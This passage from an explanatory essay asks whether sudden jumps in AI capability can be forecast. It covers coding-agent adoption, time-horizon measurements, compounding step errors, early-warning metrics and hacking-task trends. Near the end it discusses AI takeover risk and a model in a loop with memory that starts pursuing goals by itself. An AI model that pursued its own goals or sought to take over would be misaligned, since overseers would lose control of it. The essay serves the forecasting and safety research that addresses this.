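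The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies hadn't focused their training on such restricted conditions, but also notes that there was little earlier data in which to detect a change. The finding is consistent with gains that were largest where models could use tools and see the results.

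### A threshold for handing over the work

Steady progress can still cause a sudden change in how people work. Suppose a programming job takes an hour by hand. Handing it to an agent takes 20 minutes, to describe the job and review the result. If the agent fails, the programmer loses another 20 minutes clearing up and then does the job by hand. With task success *P*, the expected time in minutes is

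20 + (1 − P) × 80.

This is an illustration, not a published estimate. The agent saves time once *P* exceeds 50%. It wastes four minutes per job at 45% and saves four at 55%. A programmer whose jobs were all like this should switch at that point from never using the agent to always using it, as with an orchestrator and its tool, although the benefit is tiny at first.

METR's figures suggest a modest change of about this kind. If GPT-5 completes half of all jobs of a certain length, Opus 4.5, with a horizon 1.5 times as long, would complete about 63% of them, assuming a constant hazard rate. In the example, that improvement raises the time saved from zero to ten minutes an hour. Karpathy's switch from 20% to 80% agent use is therefore compatible with a much smaller change in what the agents could do.

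It is less clear that agents became reliable enough to work unsupervised. Karpathy warned that anyone whose code matters should "watch them like a hawk". The Decoder reports that he still saw agents make wrong assumptions and build on them without checking, and write 1,000 lines where 100 would do. The programmer with the million-line codebase also supervised Opus 4.5 closely. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, the model's 80% time horizon was only 27 minutes, slightly below that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

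Many programmers probably crossed a lower threshold, at which an agent saves more effort than it takes to supervise. Ford used Claude Code to finish neglected side projects, and found that it could work for an hour and produce a whole website that was flawed but credible. The threshold also depends on how much harm a mistake would do, so flaws that are acceptable in a personal site would not be in a payroll system.

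### Better harnesses

Programmers use agents through products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so a better harness might account for some of the change. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, credits the combination of Opus 4.5 and Claude Code. Willison adds that Anthropic and OpenAI had spent most of 2025 training models on code that a computer could check automatically, and that this training worked especially well with the companies' own harnesses. If so, the model and the harness improved together, and it may not be possible to separate their effects.

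One of the changes in November resembles the one in the ARC-AGI-3 tests. OpenAI described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as its first model trained to continue working after compaction (summarising earlier work when the context window fills up), so that it could work on a single task over millions of tokens. Willison points out that Claude Code already compacted its work automatically, so the new part was training a model to work that way.

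METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) is evidence against this explanation. It found that neither product gave better results than METR's own, simpler harnesses, at least for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. One of those harnesses does little more than let the model act, look at the result and act again. Moving METR's tests to new software also had fairly small effects. On the same tasks, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 and Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164, both well within the uncertainty ranges.

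However, METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions. A commercial harness may help more in a large, untidy project where the agent first has to find the relevant code. METR also compared harnesses only after the change had happened. A better test would run September's model in December's version of Claude Code, and December's model in September's version. Without such a test, the timing suggests that the model was the main cause, since Ford and others were already using Claude Code before November and noticed the difference when Opus 4.5 arrived.

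### Everyone trying at once

The new models came out shortly before Christmas. Fowler and Willison both think the timing mattered, because many programmers who had been too busy to experiment had two free weeks to do so. Willison recalls that the improvement took a little while to become clear, and that he and others got over-excited during the holiday and started ambitious projects they later abandoned.

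People who test a tool only occasionally will see jumps even if it improves steadily. METR estimated in January 2026 that time horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months. A programmer who tried an agent in March 2025, gave up, and tried again at Christmas would have seen all of that improvement at once. Chris Ashworth, who makes software for theatres, described a similar experience. He had checked on AI coding tools now and then for two years and thought they were garbage each time, until he tried again in January and found the result astonishing.

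Simultaneous testing can't explain every report. Karpathy was already using agents for a fifth of his coding in November, and the programmer who converted the tests had compared one model after another on the same codebase. Both noticed a real difference between successive models. The holiday better explains why so many people announced the change within a few weeks. Those announcements are also a biased sample, since people who find a new agent much like the old one have little reason to write about it.

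The dates in these accounts are also unreliable. Willison and Fowler both place GPT-5.2 in November, but Epoch lists its release as 11 December. Ford remembers a change in November and Karpathy one in December. Those dates are close enough to suggest a common cause, but they aren't precise enough to link the change to a particular model.

Returning to agents late also produces a real jump in output, as it did with the rent assistant's code runner. If the programmer in the example gave up on agents when they completed 30% of jobs and came back when they completed 75%, the expected time for an hour's work would drop at once from 60 minutes to 40. A programmer who tested every release would have started using agents at 50% and reached the same saving in small steps.

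## Could a jump be seen coming from measurements of the components?

Someone who measured the components of a system such as a coding agent might see a jump coming months before users could discover it by trying the released product, because a single step can succeed often enough to measure long before the whole task ever does. Forecasting the jump would also require knowing how the components behave together and how fast they are improving. A new kind of component could still make the forecast wrong.

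### Calculating success before it appears

Suppose the rent assistant gets a job of 200 steps, and its maker can afford to test 30,000 steps. The maker could run the whole job 150 times, or test 30,000 separate steps, estimate the step accuracy *p* and calculate p²⁰⁰. The table compares the two methods, assuming independent errors and equally hard steps. Each range covers about 95% of the results the maker might get. (The calculations under this heading and the next are illustrative and do not come from a published study.)

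| True task success | Forecast from 30,000 separate steps | Successes in 150 whole attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.006% to 0.016% | almost always none |
| 1% | 0.7% to 1.4% | 0 to 4 |
| 50% | 44% to 57% | 63 to 87 |

Early on, when nearly all whole attempts fail, testing steps separately is much more informative. If the true success rate is 1%, there is a 22% chance that all 150 attempts fail. Once the assistant succeeds half the time, whole attempts are almost as informative as separate steps.

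Rare successes can give early notice too. Under the chain formula, halving the error rate raises the task success rate to its square root, so a system that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will reach 3%, 18% and then 42% after three halvings. This gives 21 months' notice if errors halve every seven months, and 12 if they halve every four. But when the success rate is one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a success. With a majority vote of 1,001 answers instead of a chain, there would be less than a month's notice, even if errors halve every seven months.

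Partial progress is harder to turn into a forecast. In the 32-step network exercise, an average of 16 completed steps was compatible with a completion rate of 22% if the steps were equally hard, but with a rate of only about 1% if they were not. A forecaster therefore needs to know at which steps the attempts failed, as well as the average number completed.

### Small errors in step accuracy

Testing about 1,500 steps could narrow the estimate of step accuracy, *p*, to between 95% and 97%. Predicted success would then be between 19% and 38% over 32 steps, and between 0.0035% and 0.23% over 200 steps, a 65-fold range. A long chain magnifies small errors in estimating *p* as it does small gains in *p*.

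The date of the rise is easier to forecast than today's success rate. On a 200-step task, a system with a 3% error rate per step succeeds about 65 times as often as one with a 5% error rate, but the two are only about five months of progress apart if errors halve every seven months. A forecaster who doesn't know where in that range the error rate lies could still predict to within about five months when the system will reach 50% success, provided the pace of progress is known. Uncertainty about the pace matters more. Starting from a 4% error rate, the system would reach 50% success in 25 months if errors halve every seven months, and in 14 months if they halve every four.

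More testing won't help if the test steps are easier than the real ones. A component that gets 99.5% of separate test steps right should complete a 200-step task 37% of the time. If its accuracy drops to 99% during a long task, it will complete the task only 13% of the time. This is a realistic worry because models in the running-total experiments got the first turn right almost every time and then got worse. A forecaster can reduce the risk by measuring components inside the working system and checking the formula on tasks of 20 or 50 steps before using it to predict performance on 200.

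### When the wrong answers matter

Even a single step can be hard to forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the source of this difficulty in multiple-choice tests, using 12 benchmarks and five families of open models, none with more than 13 billion parameters.

On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could write next, rose reliably with training compute. The correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. The usual scoring method then ignores everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. After that step, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation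 further.

The rescaling makes prediction so much harder because it brings in the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 40%. If three wrong options have 20% each, the model answers correctly, but if one of them has 50%, it answers incorrectly. Among questions where the right option had the same probability, the probability of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude. These differences don't cancel out in the average score, because accuracy depends on whether any single wrong option has a higher probability than the right one.

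Using the Brier score did not restore the lost predictability, even though it had made apparent jumps disappear in the 2023 critique of emergent abilities. Changing the metric can therefore smooth out a jump and still leave a model's score almost as hard to predict as before.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that future work forecast the probability of every wrong option on every question, which might be possible because the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together. Similarly, a tester trying to predict when an orchestrator will start choosing the right tool would have to track both that tool and the wrong tool it is most likely to choose.

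### Following an expert's solution

A model that can't solve a problem may still be able to predict the next step of a good solution. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) used this in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* to measure progress before it shows up in test scores. They gave models worked solutions, mostly written by stronger models, and recorded how well each model predicted the next token. One measure was how often the solution's next token was among the model's five most likely choices. They combined ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens to get 80 metrics.

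Researchers first predicted how 18 models would rank on difficult reasoning benchmarks. They used some benchmarks to choose how to combine the metrics and tested the result on others. The predicted ranking had an average correlation of 0.81 with the real one, compared with 0.36 for a ranking by loss on ordinary web text.

They also tried to forecast how one model, OLMo-3-7B, would score at the end of training. They fitted curves to versions saved in the first 80,000 steps and tested them at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far. Across ten multiple-choice benchmarks, forecasts from the new metrics were off by 2.4 percentage points on average, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for those from training compute.

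Some of the individual errors behind that average were large. The new metrics gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks. On one of the others, their forecast was off by 6.9 points while the forecast from compute was almost exact, and on another it was off by 4.9 points while the forecast from loss was off by 0.1. Patel and colleagues call their forecasts comparable to the best baseline even on the benchmarks where a baseline did better, which seems generous for these two. They also found that no single metric worked best on every benchmark, so a forecaster has to choose one before knowing which will succeed.

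They have not yet tested the method on agents, where it could overestimate performance. A model reading an expert's solution always sees correct previous steps, while an agent has to continue from its own work, including any mistakes. The metrics may therefore approximate the step accuracy of an agent that has made no errors so far.

### An early sign of one ability

Part of a skill sometimes forms inside a model before the skill itself appears. For example, a model needs two attention heads to continue a repeated sequence, and one of them attends to the previous token. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used this head to predict when the ability would appear. The work is an unreviewed preprint by a single researcher, who trained very small models on one consumer graphics card.

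Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed. They learned to copy after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. The previous-token head passed a fixed threshold a median of 975 steps before a model learned to copy, and the order in which the head appeared across the runs almost exactly matched the order in which the models learned to copy. Training loss predicted that order equally well, but only a median of 50 steps ahead, when the change was already happening.

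Howe then finalized the forecasting rule and published it before training new models. The rule predicted a 300-step window in which the ability should appear. The ability appeared within that window in all ten runs of a wider model trained with less repetition, and in nine of ten runs on a new artificial language.

Two further experiments exposed weaknesses in the rule. In the first, Howe designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for reasons other than copying, and prevented ten models from learning to copy. The head still formed, and the rule gave a false alarm for all ten. The false alarms disappeared when the rule also required a slight improvement in copying. In the second, halving the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, more than doubled the gap between the sign and the ability. But across 80 runs, the sign appeared at a fairly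 constant fraction of the way to the ability, with a median of 84%. A new rule based on that fraction was right for all five runs at a learning rate Howe hadn't used before.

Even if the 84% figure held for large models, the sign of an ability that appeared three months into a training run would come only about two weeks before the ability itself. Only the developer could see it, and only if someone already knew what to look for. Howe acknowledges that most worrying capabilities have no known early sign, and that frontier developers don't have sets of runs in which they deliberately blocked an ability.

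Composite systems can produce false alarms too. A search tool may improve because users want better search, while the orchestrator still can't read its results. A forecaster who watched only the search tool would predict a useful research assistant too early.

### A trend that broke

If nobody can measure the components well enough, a forecaster can extend the trend in the whole system's results. AISI did something like this for hacking tasks, measuring the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends.

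The February estimate had looked stable, since leaving out any single model kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check can show whether one past result is distorting the trend, but not whether the next model will follow the trend. AISI itself describes its curve as an imperfect summary of past results, not a prediction.

AISI can't yet tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one, partly because its tests were almost too easy for them. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

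Six tasks are too few to show how reliable a model is on long work in general. A model that solves only 80% of all tasks of that length would still solve all six in a random sample 26% of the time. The human times are also uncertain, because experts estimated most of them without timing anyone.

A forecaster who relies on trends needs tests that will still be hard for the next model. Otherwise, the results stop being informative when the trend breaks, which is when they would be most useful.

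### A component that didn't exist yet

Forecasts can also fail because a new kind of model arrives, as reasoning models did in late 2024. Measurements of earlier models could not have shown the one-off gain or the faster trend that Epoch AI found on three of its four measures. For example, even a very precise measurement of DeepSeek-V3's accuracy at addition would not have predicted how many more numbers its reasoning version could add.

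Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data and checking how well it predicted later results. Two straight lines did best, one of them for reasoning models. A forecaster in early 2024 could not have drawn that line because there were no reasoning models to plot.

Even in hindsight, the analysis can't give a precise rate of progress, because on any one measure, several curves that keep accelerating fit the data about as well as the two lines. It also can't isolate the cause of the speedup, because companies made two changes over the same few months. They gave models more computing power to answer each question, and they trained them more by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. The measures that sped up were mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, and other kinds of work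 may not have gained as much.

Component measurements are still useful after such a change if someone repeats them. The first reasoning model immediately gave forecasters a new starting point, but they needed several more models to see that the trend had become steeper.

### How much warning would people get?

Some people expect little warning because they think a steady rise in an underlying skill can still suddenly change what an AI system can do in practice. Their usual example is coding agents, and they fear the same pattern with persuasion or hacking. Several dangerous abilities may arrive close together if they depend on the same general skill, and if one lags behind, the others will be well developed by the time it arrives.

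Computer chess is another popular example. By one account, chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year, while grandmasters went from winning 90% of their games against computers in 2000 to losing 90% ten years later. But on the Elo scale, which converts rating differences into expected scores, raising a program's expected score from 10% to 90% takes about 763 points, or 15 years at 50 points a year. The five-year difference matches the size of the 2007 discontinuity that AI Impacts found, but only roughly, because the figures come from different sources. Steady progress alone would have made the change slower than this account suggests, and anyone who followed the ratings could have predicted it years ahead.

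The philosopher Will MacAskill expects gradual progress to give useful warning. In a review of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quoted in the online discussion *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, he wrote that "sudden, sharp, large leaps in intelligence now look unlikely." He accepted that AI might go from automating AI research to true superintelligence in months or years, but considered the period in between crucial. During that time, people could use AI systems to help make the next ones safe, and would learn much more about what the first superintelligent systems will be like.

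MacAskill's view allows for a steep rise in practical ability. The disagreement is over whether people can learn what they need to know about the stronger systems from the weaker ones. In MacAskill's account, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book, thinks a gradual build-up has little value, because people still have to succeed on the first attempt with an AI that could take over. MacAskill sides with Paul Christiano, who agrees that there is only one first critical attempt but thinks people can learn a lot from experiments and failures before it.

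Composite systems give some support to both views. Testing an agent on a 50-step task shows how often it makes ordinary errors, which will also occur in a 200-step task. But the test may not reveal that the agent forgets an instruction after 150 steps.

One commenter in the same discussion imagined an existing language model running continuously in a loop, with long-term memory and instructions for using it. The model would be no more intelligent than before, but it could suddenly start to pursue goals by itself. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that better memory can greatly raise a model's score, though on simple games. Tests of the model alone would miss such a change, so testers who want early warning need to test new harnesses as well as new models.

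The amount of warning also depends on how fast AI research moves. A transition that takes 18 months today would take four and a half months if research went four times as fast. Developers would have most of the early evidence, because they can test single steps and saved versions of a model before release. If they publish only which tasks a finished system completes, everyone else will get much less warning.
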